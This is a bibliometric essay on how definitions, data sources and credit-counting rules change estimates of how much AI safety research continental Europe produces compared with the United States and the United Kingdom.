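Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025. The study covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics. It also uses DeepSeek models and four similar classes, but it sorts the papers twice. The first round keeps borderline cases, giving 3,172 safety papers, and the second drops those where safety is only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

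Some of Silva's rules for borderline cases rest on fine distinctions. Research on how a model represents information counts as safety, even if the model is a toy, but research on explaining a system's decision to a rejected loan applicant would count as ethics. Research on attacking a language model counts as safety, while research on the same kind of attack against a small image classifier counts as reliability.

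The number of conferences accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two counts in 2025:

| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The overall totals, 2,328 and 2,182, are close only because the count of three conferences also includes 999 papers from 2026 and nine from 2019. Over the six years that both studies cover, the totals are 1,320 and 2,182, but the shares of papers counted as AI safety are almost identical (3.2% and 3.1%). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since models from the same company may make the same mistakes. The studies also agree less on individual subjects. Silva has fewer papers on adversarial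 robustness than the other count (127 against 298) but more on red-teaming (422 against 286), though the boundary between these two subjects doesn't affect the total.

For 2019 to 2024, ETO's estimated total is about 96 times the three-conference count of 585 papers. The definition can't account for most of the difference, because ETO also covers journals, preprints and thousands of smaller conferences. Separating the effect of the definition from that of coverage requires applying two definitions to the same papers.

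Silva provides such a test by comparing labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, kept those that matched any of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Their definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and verification of ordinary models.

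Silva could match 4,317 of these papers. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of them as safety. Silva's first round put only 27% of those in safety, and the rest in reliability (31%), general machine learning (32%) and ethics (10%). The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where 81% of papers stayed in the same class.

A narrower definition can remove almost three quarters of the safety papers from the same set, though not all of that drop comes from disagreement about what safety means. Many of the papers that Silva placed in general machine learning use safety words in another sense, such as "conservative" reinforcement learning, and some may be errors in the earlier list. The comparison also doesn't show how many papers Silva would count that Roytburg and Miller left out.

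### Whether the definition changes Europe's standing

Neither narrow count gives totals by country, so the best available test is how Europe does in different parts of the broad field. The clusters Toner and Acharya studied help because they separate three subjects.

Toner and Acharya first looked for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI, and found 42. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters, then read a sample of abstracts and dropped the clusters where fewer than 40% of papers were relevant. The eight that remained predate an August 2021 update of CSET's data. The EU here excludes the UK.

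| Subject | Papers | Estimated share that is relevant | Position of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 92% | Level with the "Rest of World" group, in a field that the United States leads |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 84% | Close second to the United States |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 63% or 72% | Second to the United States, but with little recent growth |

(The relevance figures combine Toner and Acharya's estimates for each cluster, which have a margin of 10 points. They give two different estimates for two of the reward learning clusters, hence the two numbers.)

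The EU's standing depends a lot on which subjects are counted. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, may have encouraged interpretability research because people thought the law might give users a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If that's correct, a definition of AI safety that includes interpretability will favour Europe more than one focused on attacks on models.

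Including reward learning can inflate a region's count of safety papers. This research tries to have an AI system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. However, most papers in the largest of the three clusters are about robots that copy human demonstrations, and Toner and Acharya weren't sure these should count as safety. Their clusters are least accurate on reward learning, so any region that does a lot of robotics research gets credit for papers that have little to do with safety.

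Continental Europe looks weaker on the Almanac's page for adversarial machine learning:

| Country | Articles on adversarial machine learning | Rank | Rank in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 6,064 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 905 | 7 | 3 |

According to ETO, the UK has 55% more articles than Germany on this subject, although Germany is slightly ahead in safety as a whole. The United States has 6.7 articles for each German one, compared with 4.6 in safety as a whole. No other continental country is in the top ten, so France and Italy can each have at most 641 articles, Singapore's count in tenth place. The hubs' published counts add up to at least 3.4 times the combined total for Germany, France and Italy, again without removing joint papers.

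Many of China's articles on ETO's adversarial page must be outside ETO's safety count, even though ETO's definition of safety covers malicious inputs, because China has more articles on this page than the 6,772 on ETO's safety page. For most of its subject pages, ETO uses what it calls a liberal standard, which counts each article towards three subjects. If the adversarial page works this way, it probably includes papers that only touch on attacks. I trust the change in Germany's rank more than the exact ratios.

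Europe seems to do better in clusters on "trustworthy AI", a term that covers privacy, explainability, robustness and fairness. In ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2*, at least one European country is among the top three producers in 13 of 18 clusters. This count includes the UK in Europe and gives third place in a small cluster the same weight as first place in a large one. It shows that European countries are active across the field, but not how much Europe publishes compared with the United States.

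Another study, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Responsible AI*, collected 17,799 articles from 2015 to October 2023. France's CNRS has the most of any institution, with 183, compared with 156 for Xidian University in China, 122 for Carnegie Mellon and 108 for Oxford. This ranking is weak evidence about AI safety in Europe.

One problem is that Zhang and colleagues collected AI papers by searching titles and keywords for words such as "fair", "bias", "reliable", "privacy" or "security". Most of the articles they matched to specific principles were about privacy and security, whereas ETO excludes most privacy research. CNRS is also a national agency with researchers all over France, so comparing it with a single university isn't very informative. Its 183 articles are only 1% of the total, and France comes behind China, the United States, India, the UK and Germany.

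CNRS also drops off the list when Zhang and colleagues count only the 380 articles that use the term "responsible AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. The University of Texas at Austin leads the 16 institutions listed, with 16 articles. Five of the 16 are in continental Europe: Umeå University in Sweden (11), the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Bologna and Amsterdam (7 each), and Delft (6). Six are American and three are British. None are Chinese, although five of the top ten institutions in the full collection are. With counts this small, one productive research group could move a university several places.

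Continental Europe therefore does best where the definition covers explainability and broader questions of responsibility, and worse where it centres on attacks. Research on misalignment and severe misuse is distinct from all of these subjects. A narrow definition might change the hubs' 3.0 to 1 lead. If 27% of the hubs' safety articles met it (the share that Silva's first round kept from Roytburg and Miller's list) but only 15% of those from Germany, France and Italy did, the lead would grow to 5.4 to 1. If the share were 27% in both regions, the lead would stay the same.

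The 15% is hypothetical, so the example only shows how sensitive the ratio is. For those three countries to match the hubs, their articles would have to meet the narrow definition three times as often as the hubs' articles. That seems very unlikely because most dedicated safety organisations are American or British. The hubs would probably still lead under a narrow definition, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

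### The case for each definition

The main argument for a broad definition is that people disagree about what safety is. ETO wanted to cover a wide range of reasonable views, and a count that includes too much can still serve as an upper limit for people with narrower interests. A broad count also depends less on researchers using the vocabulary of the Anglophone hubs, so it can include papers on verifying neural networks that never mention misalignment.

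Silva adopts the narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action, but objects to what it leaves out. Of the 2,182 safety papers, none names Black communities and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Some papers in the collection found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align models, harmed speakers of African American English. Silva's classification counts these papers as ethics, even though they describe a failure of a safety method. I find Silva's objection strong, because research on whether a safety method works should surely count as safety research.

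Moving from the broad definition to the narrow one also doesn't isolate research on catastrophic risks. In Silva's data, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. In the count of three conferences, 101 of 2,328 papers are on these subjects. Both counts exclude blog posts and company reports, where more of this work may appear.

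A broad total can grow for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. If a hundred more computer science departments started publishing on explaining medical image classifiers, Europe's safety output would rise sharply, but its ability to assess a frontier model might stay the same. Silva keeps reliability separate partly to prevent this, since almost any improvement to a model makes it more reliable in some way. ETO's total is of little help in deciding whether Europe has enough researchers to study loss of control.

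The broad definition also appears to combine separate groups of researchers. In Roytburg and Miller's network of co-authors, 83% of collaborations are between authors in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. A country could therefore be strong in one community and have few contacts in the other.

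The 83% figure makes the divide look cleaner than it is. Of the authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but that share is still 53% when the labels are random. Most of that concentration would exist without any divide, because a few people have a great many co-authors.

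For comparing Europe with the hubs, the narrow definition fits better if the concern is severe risks from advanced AI, and the broad one if it is the reliability and fairness of AI in general. A study can use both definitions by labelling each paper by subject and adding up the subjects in different ways. Silva says that readers who prefer a broader definition can add the reliability class to the safety class. Matching the labels to the authors' countries would give both comparisons for the same set of papers.

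## Choosing a source of papers and checking what it misses

A definition can only sort papers that a study has already collected, so the next choice is where to get them. Most counts of AI safety research use one of four sources:

| Source | What enters | What it misses | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged Academic Corpus | Articles and preprints from several databases | Blog posts, unpublished company research, many Chinese journals | Frontier laboratories, small non-profits and China |
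| OpenAlex with ETO's safety labels | Works in an open index | Papers that appear only on company websites; many abstracts and affiliations | Anthropic and OpenAI; perhaps European engineers |
| Conference proceedings | Papers that the chosen conferences accept | Workshop papers, forum posts, technical reports, journals | Non-profits in the hubs; European groups that publish elsewhere |
| Lists from laboratories' websites | Whatever the chosen organisations publish | Everyone who isn't on the list | Most of continental Europe |

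### The Merged Academic Corpus

The Merged Academic Corpus is probably the most complete of the four, but people outside Georgetown can only see it through ETO's tools, because some of the data comes from commercial providers whose licences don't allow ETO to release it. A researcher in Munich can't check whether her papers are included, and outsiders can't rerun the older counts to find out why the American total fell. The list of sources is also slightly uncertain, because the corpus's own documentation includes Papers with Code, but the documentation for ETO's *Research and Patent Clusters Dataset* lists only the other four sources.

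About half of the articles in the corpus (51%) have no abstract, so the classifier has at most a title to work from. That figure is for all subjects, and it must be much lower for recent AI papers, because arXiv requires an abstract.

The corpus also lacks research that was never made public, which ETO says may include a lot of commercial and military work, and ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals. Neither gap should affect coverage of continental Europe much. The Almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract, which could exclude some French or German papers, but probably few in AI.

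### OpenAlex and the free safety labels

OpenAlex is free to download. Since April 2024, ETO has also published the *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*, a free set of tables that label works as relevant or not to AI, AI safety and several other subjects. The labels come from the same classifier as the Almanac's figures and have the same errors. But anyone can combine them with the authors and affiliations in OpenAlex to calculate figures that the Almanac doesn't publish, such as a total for continental Europe that counts each joint paper once.

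*Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) searched OpenAlex for 3,084,686 preprints from arXiv and several other servers and found 97.8% of them. Its copy of OpenAlex seems to date from May 2025, before OpenAlex moved to the Walden system, so the current figure may be different. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, found that every index it tried lagged on recent preprints.

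OpenAlex is weaker on conferences. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) reports that OpenAlex often lacked the names of computer science conferences and journals or listed the same one under several names. A search for "NeurIPS" will therefore miss some NeurIPS papers. The researchers got around this by starting from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and matching 3.7 million of its papers to OpenAlex records.

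Missing abstracts could matter more for Europe than for the Anglophone hubs. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found no abstract for 40% of the 271.3 million works in the standard version of OpenAlex. They cite a study which found that in 2023 and 2024 some large publishers, including Elsevier and the engineering association IEEE, deposited no abstracts with Crossref, a registry that supplies much of OpenAlex's data. IEEE publishes a great deal of research on robotics and self-driving cars, and German companies are strong in both. A classifier is unlikely to flag a paper based only on a title like "Motion Planning for Urban Intersections", even if the abstract is all about safety. ETO can take some abstracts from its other sources, and many authors also post their papers on arXiv, so it's hard to tell how many European papers this affects.

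### Why Anthropic seemed to be missing

The best-known gap in OpenAlex is its coverage of Anthropic, a frontier laboratory. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched OpenAlex for each organisation by its registry identifier and reported that it had no papers from Anthropic, though they write in the appendix only that Anthropic and OpenAI publications can be "sparse". They therefore added papers and research posts from the two companies' websites to their data.

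Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors, which gave Anthropic the equivalent of 62 papers and OpenAI 64. If they had used only OpenAlex, they would have counted no papers for Anthropic.

Many of Anthropic's papers are on arXiv, though, including the one on Constitutional AI. If OpenAlex has nearly all arXiv preprints, it probably had many of these papers too but didn't link them to Anthropic. They would then count towards the world total but possibly not towards the American one. Chinese journal articles have a similar problem. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that OpenAlex links only 44% of them to an institution.

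Such omissions matter less in a larger count. Even if all of Anthropic's papers were about safety and the Almanac had none of them, adding 62 would raise the Almanac's American total of 11,829 by about 0.5%. Full counting would give Anthropic somewhat more than 62, but the effect would still be small. In a narrow count of a few hundred papers, the same omission could change the result noticeably.

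A single missing paper can also have a large effect on citation counts. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which had about 13,000 citations. They had credited OpenAI with 17,709 citations, so including the paper would have raised the total by 73%. Their dataset did contain an earlier version, with a different title and no citations.

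### What proceedings leave out

Conference proceedings are easier to check than a large database because each conference publishes a list of accepted papers. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) uses titles, authors and affiliations from the websites of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR and from OpenReview, a peer-review site. Some affiliations were missing or too vague to place.

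Covering more conferences takes more sources. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) combined five sources to assemble 141,710 papers on language processing and machine learning. The largest source, DBLP, supplied 44% of the papers.

Even a complete set of proceedings would miss much safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety and that new work often comes out as preprints or blog posts. Workshop papers are also usually missing from the main proceedings, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added those from a NeurIPS safety workshop separately. Proceedings don't include technical reports or posts on forums such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers discuss early results.

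Counting only papers from machine-learning conferences misses some of the hubs' work, because many of their non-profits publish on their own websites. It also misses some work from continental Europe, where a group that verifies car software may prefer an engineering journal to NeurIPS. The conference counts described earlier aren't broken down by country, so we can't tell from them which region is undercounted more.

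### Collecting papers from laboratories by hand

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), looked for safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a paper qualified if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. The researchers read through the websites, used a program to search arXiv titles for safety terms, and checked the results by hand.

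They ended up with 80 papers. Most were about improving human feedback (31), which companies use to train models towards answers people prefer, or mechanistic interpretability (19), which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Adding all 80 to the 585 safety papers counted at the three big machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2024 would raise the total by 14%. The real increase would be smaller, because some of the 80 surely appeared at those conferences.

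Collecting papers by hand also misses some. Delaney and colleagues left some arXiv papers out of their first version because of a fault in the code, and later corrected the omission. Their first-author rule excludes papers that company staff helped with but didn't lead, unless the company posted them. They also left out unpublished research and anything that wasn't a paper. They give several reasons a company might not publish, including that a safety method can also make a model more capable, so publishing it could help competitors.

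A count can also include blog posts. The 2026 count of the laboratories' own publications did this for OpenAI and Anthropic but used papers for DeepMind. It also covered different periods, since OpenAI's posts went back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, while DeepMind's index started in 2023. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which the count had apparently missed, and gave 15 examples from a list generated by a language model. If all 15 were missing, Anthropic's total would rise from 86 to at least 101.

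Strauss and colleagues included research posts but excluded system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. So a laboratory's measured output depends on whether researchers count papers, posts or both, and on which of its websites they search.

None of these collections includes an organisation based in continental Europe, which was reasonable for studies of the leading AI companies. But using them in a regional comparison would add missing research from the hubs and none from the continent, where Bosch or the French AI company Mistral may also have research that the databases lack.

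### Seed lists favour places that are already known

A seed list is a set of known organisations whose papers a study collects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their list of 35 organisations from earlier surveys and research agendas, and used it to extend an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers.

The list gives no locations. Judging by their headquarters, about half the organisations are American and a third are British. The Prague group mentioned earlier is the only one clearly based in continental Europe. Google and Meta have research offices in Zurich and Paris, so some of the American companies' papers could come from the continent.

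The Technical University of Munich, which ranks high in the Almanac, is missing from the list, as are ETH Zurich and CNRS. Munich may be missing partly because most of its articles fit only the broad definition. But a reader can't tell from the list whether an institution has no relevant papers or earlier surveys overlooked it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to compare the ideas of safety and ethics researchers, so the geography of their list does little harm to their own results. For a comparison of regions it would be a serious problem:

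Observed ratio = true ratio × (share of hub papers the list covers ÷ share of continental papers the list covers)

Suppose the hubs have 300 safety papers and the continent has 100. If the organisations on the list wrote 80% of the hubs' papers but only 20% of the continent's, a study would find 240 and 20, making the hubs' lead look like 12 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

The large databases probably err the other way, because they handle university papers well but miss laboratory papers or fail to credit them to the laboratories. This makes the hubs' lead in the Almanac more convincing, because filling those gaps would more likely widen the lead than close it.

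A study could build a less biased seed list from data instead of reputation. For instance, it could take every institution in the world that has at least ten OpenAlex papers with the safety label, then search all of their websites for more. This would still miss institutions that publish very little in the usual venues, but the same rule would apply in Europe and the Anglophone hubs.

### How to build an open count

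The free labels make it possible to build a count that other people can check:

1. Download OpenAlex and the ETO labels from the same month. Both have a column called `id` with OpenAlex's identifier for each work, so a program can join them on that column.
2. Keep the works from the chosen years for which `is_ai_safety` is true. If that column is empty, look at `is_ai`. A value of false there means that the model judged the work not to be about AI, and an empty value means that the work had no English title or abstract to judge. Comparing the number of empty values in each country would show whether language excludes many European papers.
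3. Merge different versions of the same paper, starting with shared identifiers such as the DOI and then comparing titles and authors.
4. Search for each laboratory paper by title. If OpenAlex has it without an affiliation, add the affiliation to the existing record. Only create a new record if there isn't one, and mark it so that readers can see the total with and without these additions.

Borrego and Urbano describe another 192 million records, with poorer metadata, that users can add to the standard version of OpenAlex. Some of these come from DataCite, the agency that registers arXiv's DOIs. A study should state whether it used them, because they could affect how many preprints it finds.

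Rules for merging versions of a paper can miss matches. The researchers who matched DBLP to OpenAlex required the same year, the same order of authors' last names and titles that differed by no more than 25%. The rule on years would fail for a preprint from November 2024 that a conference published in 2025, so a safety count should allow a gap of a year or two. The rule on titles would fail for the OpenAI paper that Strauss and colleagues were missing, because its title differs by about 36% from that of its earlier version, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Only a person who knew the work, or a program that compared the texts, would recognise them as versions of one project.

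Here is how the steps might change a comparison, with invented numbers:

| Step | Hubs | Continental Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with the safety label | 1,200 | 400 | 3.0 |
| After merging duplicates | 1,020 | 360 | 2.8 |
| After adding missing affiliations | 1,055 | 360 | 2.9 |
| After adding papers that OpenAlex lacks | 1,095 | 366 | 3.0 |

In this example, the hubs have more duplicates, because their researchers post more preprints, but they also have more missing laboratory papers. The two corrections almost cancel out, so a study that made only one would be further from the right answer than one that made neither.

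The last step is to test the finished collection against papers found another way. Someone could draw 100 safety papers from each region, using researchers' CVs instead of the websites already searched, and count how many are in the collection. If it had 80 of the hubs' papers and 95 of the continent's, the estimated totals would be 1,095 ÷ 0.80 = 1,369 and 366 ÷ 0.95 = 385, and the hubs' lead would grow to 3.6 to 1. The margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 9 points, so the test would show that the collection covers the hubs less completely than the continent, but it would not be enough to estimate the ratio precisely.

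## Assigning papers to countries and institutions

Researchers comparing countries have to decide which country gets credit for each paper. This is easy for a paper written entirely in Munich, but harder for one by a team in Zurich and Berkeley. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, found 32 ways of sharing the credit. She cites a sample of 99 bibliometric studies, in which the choice of method could affect the results of about two thirds. Many researchers don't explain why they chose a particular method.

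### Three counting rules

Three simple rules cover most comparisons of countries. For each paper, a region's credit is:

- Full counting: 1 if at least one author is in the region, otherwise 0
- Fractional counting: authors in the region ÷ all authors of the paper
- First-author counting: 1 if the first author is in the region, otherwise 0

The region's total is the sum of its credits. Imagine a collection of three papers:

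- Paper A has three authors in Zurich, including the first, and one in Berkeley.
- Paper B has two authors, both in Munich.
- Paper C has four authors in London, including the first, and one in Paris.

| Rule | Continental Europe (A + B + C) | Anglophone hubs (A + B + C) | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 5 |
| Fractional | 0.75 + 1 + 0.20 = 1.95 | 0.25 + 0 + 0.80 = 1.05 | 3 |
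| First-author | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 |

Continental Europe leads under every rule, by 1.5 to 1 under full counting and 2 to 1 under first-author counting. The author in Paris adds a whole paper to the continent's total under full counting, a fifth of a paper under fractional counting and nothing under first-author counting. Full counting also gives five credits for three papers.

Fractional counting can give equal weight to each author, address, organisation or country. Waltman and van Eck (2015) compare these versions in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*. If each country had equal weight, London and Paris would each get half of paper C, even though London has four of the five authors. Waltman and van Eck prefer to count by authors or addresses because an organisation with nine of a paper's ten authors probably did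 more than half of the work.

First-author counting assumes that the first author contributed most. It doesn't work where authors list their names alphabetically, as some theorists do. In machine learning the last author is often the senior researcher who runs the group, so the rule tends to credit the country and institution of the junior researcher who did the work and ignore those of the supervisor.

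### Participation or contribution

Full counting measures how many papers a region took part in, while fractional counting estimates how much of the work it did. Waltman and van Eck accept both interpretations but consider fractional counting essential for comparing countries and organisations. Their main reason is that joint papers tend to attract more citations, and full counting includes those papers several times.

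Official statistics have used both rules. *Different Outcomes of Different Counting Methods for Publications and Citations* (Gauffriau and Larsen, 2005) reports that the European Commission used full counting in its 2003 report on science indicators, arguing that there is no fair way to divide a paper. The US National Science Foundation used fractional counting in 2004. The OECD switched from full to fractional counting between 1999 and 2001 without comment, so a reader comparing the two editions could have mistaken the effect of the new rule for a change in research.

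The Commission had a point, because co-authors rarely contribute equally. Waltman and van Eck reply that over thousands of papers the errors should mostly cancel out, and that full counting gives co-authors equal weight too. But the errors cancel out only if they are random. If students in Zurich or Prague regularly did most of the work on papers with several senior co-authors in California, fractional counting would consistently give continental Europe too little credit.

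Another objection is that fractional counting discourages collaboration. The Zurich team gets 0.75 of a credit for paper A, but would get a full credit if it dropped its Berkeley co-author. Waltman and van Eck answer that full counting rewards collaboration unfairly, and that anyone who wants to encourage collaboration should measure it separately. The incentive hardly matters in a comparison that nobody uses to allocate funding.

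Gauffriau and Larsen (2005) warn in *Counting methods are decisive for rankings based on publication and citation studies* that rankings based on different counting rules can't be compared. This applies to counts of AI safety papers too. The Almanac credits Google with 363 articles using full counting, while Strauss and colleagues credit five AI companies with a combined 255 safety papers using fractional counting, so the ratio between the two numbers means very little.

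### How much the rule changes real counts

Shrestha and colleagues counted their papers on AI bias in two ways:

| Country | Papers with any author there | Papers with the first author there | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 337 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 47 | 41% |
| Germany | 60 | 39 | 35% |
| China | 60 | 51 | 15% |
| Italy | 27 | 18 | 33% |

The UK is ahead of China by any author and behind it by first author. The American lead over the UK grows from 4.9 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, and over Germany from 6.5 to 1 to 8.6 to 1. (The study gives the British total as 70 in one place, which would make the UK's fall 33%.)

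The comparison of regions changes less. With joint papers removed, the hubs lead Germany and Italy by 439 papers to 79, or 5.6 to 1. First-author counts need no such correction, because each paper has one first author. By that count, the hubs have 384 papers (337 + 47) and Germany and Italy have 57 (39 + 18), or 6.7 to 1.

Companies can lose even more than countries when only the leading organisation gets credit for a paper. In the 2026 conference count, this rule cuts Google DeepMind's total by 61%, from 107 papers to 42. MATS, a research fellowship programme based in Berkeley, then ranks first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46.

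The team behind that count treated companies more strictly than other organisations. A company got credit only for papers it led, but a fellowship programme could get credit for a mention in the acknowledgments. The team also admits that its software sometimes credited Mila with papers its members had only co-authored or mentored, so Mila's narrow lead over DeepMind means little. The fellowship rule could also hide European work if someone sorted the organisations by country, because a paper by an ETH Zurich student on a MATS fellowship might count as American.

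Google's position among the bias papers similarly depends on the rule. In research on general fairness, Shrestha and colleagues give Google 18.6% of the credit among the 20 leading institutions when they count all authors, but 9.6% when they count only first authors. Carnegie Mellon's share rises from 11.1% to 15.8% with the switch to first authors. In their all-author figures for institutions, they count each author separately, so a paper with six Google authors counts six times for Google, whereas it would count once under the Almanac's rule.

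Strauss and colleagues applied fractional counting to safety papers. They began with 795 papers from six American universities and 383 from five AI companies. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors reduced these totals to the equivalent of 438 and 255, so the universities had 1.7 times as many papers as the companies, down from 2.1 times. About two fifths of the original credit went to co-authors at other organisations, probably including some in Europe.

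No one seems to have published fractional counts of safety papers by country, but there are good figures for science as a whole. Gauffriau and Larsen used data from 2001, and Waltman and van Eck used papers from 2009 and 2010:

| Country | Share of papers with foreign co-authors, 2001 | Fall from full to fractional, 2001 | Fall from full to fractional, 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 12% | 16% |
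| United Kingdom | 37% | 21% | 32% (England only) |
| Germany | 42% | 24% | 29% |
| France | 43% | 24% | 30% |
| Italy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| Switzerland | 53% | 33% | 42% |

The size of the fall depends on two things:

Fall = share of papers with foreign co-authors × average share of foreign authors on those papers

For Germany in 2001, this gives 0.417 × 0.57, or 24%. The second number varies little between these countries, from 0.51 for the United States to 0.61 for Switzerland, so European countries lose more mainly because more of their papers are international. An American researcher who wants a specialist collaborator can often find one in another state, while a Swiss researcher is more likely to look abroad.

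Full counting therefore tends to overstate continental Europe's output relative to that of the United States. The three invented papers showed the opposite because continental authors wrote most of paper A and all of paper B.

Applying the falls for 2009–2010 to the Almanac's country counts gives a rough idea of the effect on AI safety. The hubs' count drops from 14,300 articles to about 11,600, and the count for Germany, France and Italy drops from 4,794 to about 3,400. The ratio between them therefore rises from 3.0 to 3.4, and the falls for 2001 give the same result. Safety researchers may collaborate abroad more or less often than other scientists, so the second digit of the 3.4 isn't reliable.

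Germany and the UK are still too close to rank. Germany's 5% lead in the Almanac becomes 9% with the later figures and 1% with the earlier ones. The later figures probably exaggerate the UK's loss, because they come from a database that treats England and Scotland as different countries. It counts a paper from Oxford and Edinburgh as international, even if all the authors are British.

For large collections, the method of fractional counting matters much less than the choice between full and fractional counting. In Waltman and van Eck's data on 25 countries, switching between fractional counts by author, address and organisation changed no country's total by as much as 1.5%. First-author totals were also close to fractional ones: Germany had 126,953 papers by first author and 128,595 by share of authors. A study with only first-author data can therefore use it as a reasonable substitute for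 fractional counts of countries, but not for a collection as small as 60 papers.

### Why country totals don't add up to a regional total

Adding up the Almanac's figures for Germany, France and Italy, which gives 4,794 articles, counts their joint papers more than once. The correct total would be:

Germany + France + Italy − (Germany and France) − (Germany and Italy) − (France and Italy) + (all three)

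The brackets stand for joint papers. The last term is there because a paper with authors in all three countries appears three times in the first three terms and drops out completely when the pairs come off. The Almanac publishes none of the four numbers in brackets, which leaves only bounds:

- Upper bound: 4,794, if no paper has authors in more than one of the three countries
- Lower bound: 2,588, the German total, if every French and Italian paper also has a German author

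By the same reasoning, the total for the United States and the UK is between 11,829 and 14,300. The hubs could then lead by as little as 2.5 to 1 (11,829 ÷ 4,794) or as much as 5.5 to 1 (14,300 ÷ 2,588).

Neither extreme is realistic, but the bias papers help narrow the range. Among those papers, joint work makes up 6% of the summed totals for the United States and the UK, and 9% of those for Germany and Italy. Adding France creates two more pairs of countries, so 10 to 15% is a reasonable guess for all three. Subtracting these shares would leave the hubs with about 13,400 articles and the three continental countries with 4,100 to 4,300, a ratio of between 3.1 and 3.3 to 1. The simple sum gives 3.0 to 1, so double counting makes little difference.

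Double counting would matter more for the whole continent, because each added country brings joint papers with all the others. Small countries with many foreign co-authors, such as Switzerland, bring proportionally more. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that critics often object to full counting because the countries' totals add up to more papers than the world has published.

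The solution is to go back to the individual papers in OpenAlex and treat the continent as a single unit. A paper gets one credit if any author is in a continental country, even if it lists several of those countries.

With fractional counting by author, country counts add up to the correct regional total. Gauffriau and colleagues (2007) found in *Publication, cooperation and productivity measures* that this is also true of first-author counting, but not of full counting or of fractional counting that gives each country equal weight. Suppose a paper has one author each in Munich, Paris and Boston. If each country gets equal weight, Germany and France get a third each, or two thirds together. But if continental Europe counts as one unit, it shares the paper equally with the United States and gets half. Counting by author gives continental Europe two thirds either way.

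### Missing and misplaced affiliations

All of these rules require the database to record where the authors worked. Waltman and van Eck found no address for only 1.9% of 2.46 million papers in Web of Science, a selective commercial database. The Merged Academic Corpus covers a much wider range of material and has larger gaps. ETO has no author data for 21% of its articles and no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus. These two figures cover all subjects, and the second is a share of organisations rather than papers, so neither shows how many safety papers lack a country.

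Missing countries distort a comparison only if they are more common in one region than in the other:

True ratio of hubs to continent = observed ratio × (share of the continent's papers with a known country ÷ share of the hubs' papers with a known country)

If the database could assign a country to 90% of the continent's papers but only 75% of the hubs', a measured lead of 3.0 to 1 for the hubs would really be 3.6 to 1.

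Some papers have affiliations for only part of the team. Suppose the database has no affiliation for the Berkeley author of paper A. Under full counting, the continent's lead over the hubs goes from 3 to 2 to 3 to 1. Under fractional counting, the result depends on what the study does with the missing author:

- If it still divides by four authors, the score is 1.95 to 0.80, and 0.25 of a paper belongs to no one.
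- If it divides by the three authors it can place, the score is 2.20 to 0.80.

The first method is more conservative, because the second credits Zurich with work done in Berkeley. Waltman and van Eck faced a related problem with papers that listed addresses but didn't match them to authors. They assumed that every author was affiliated with every address.

Multinational companies cause a different kind of error. ETO copies each organisation's country from a public registry, so if its software matches a paper from Google's Zurich research office to Google's entry for the United States, the paper will count as American. A paper from one of Bosch's American research centres may likewise count as German, but Google has almost four times as many safety articles as Bosch.

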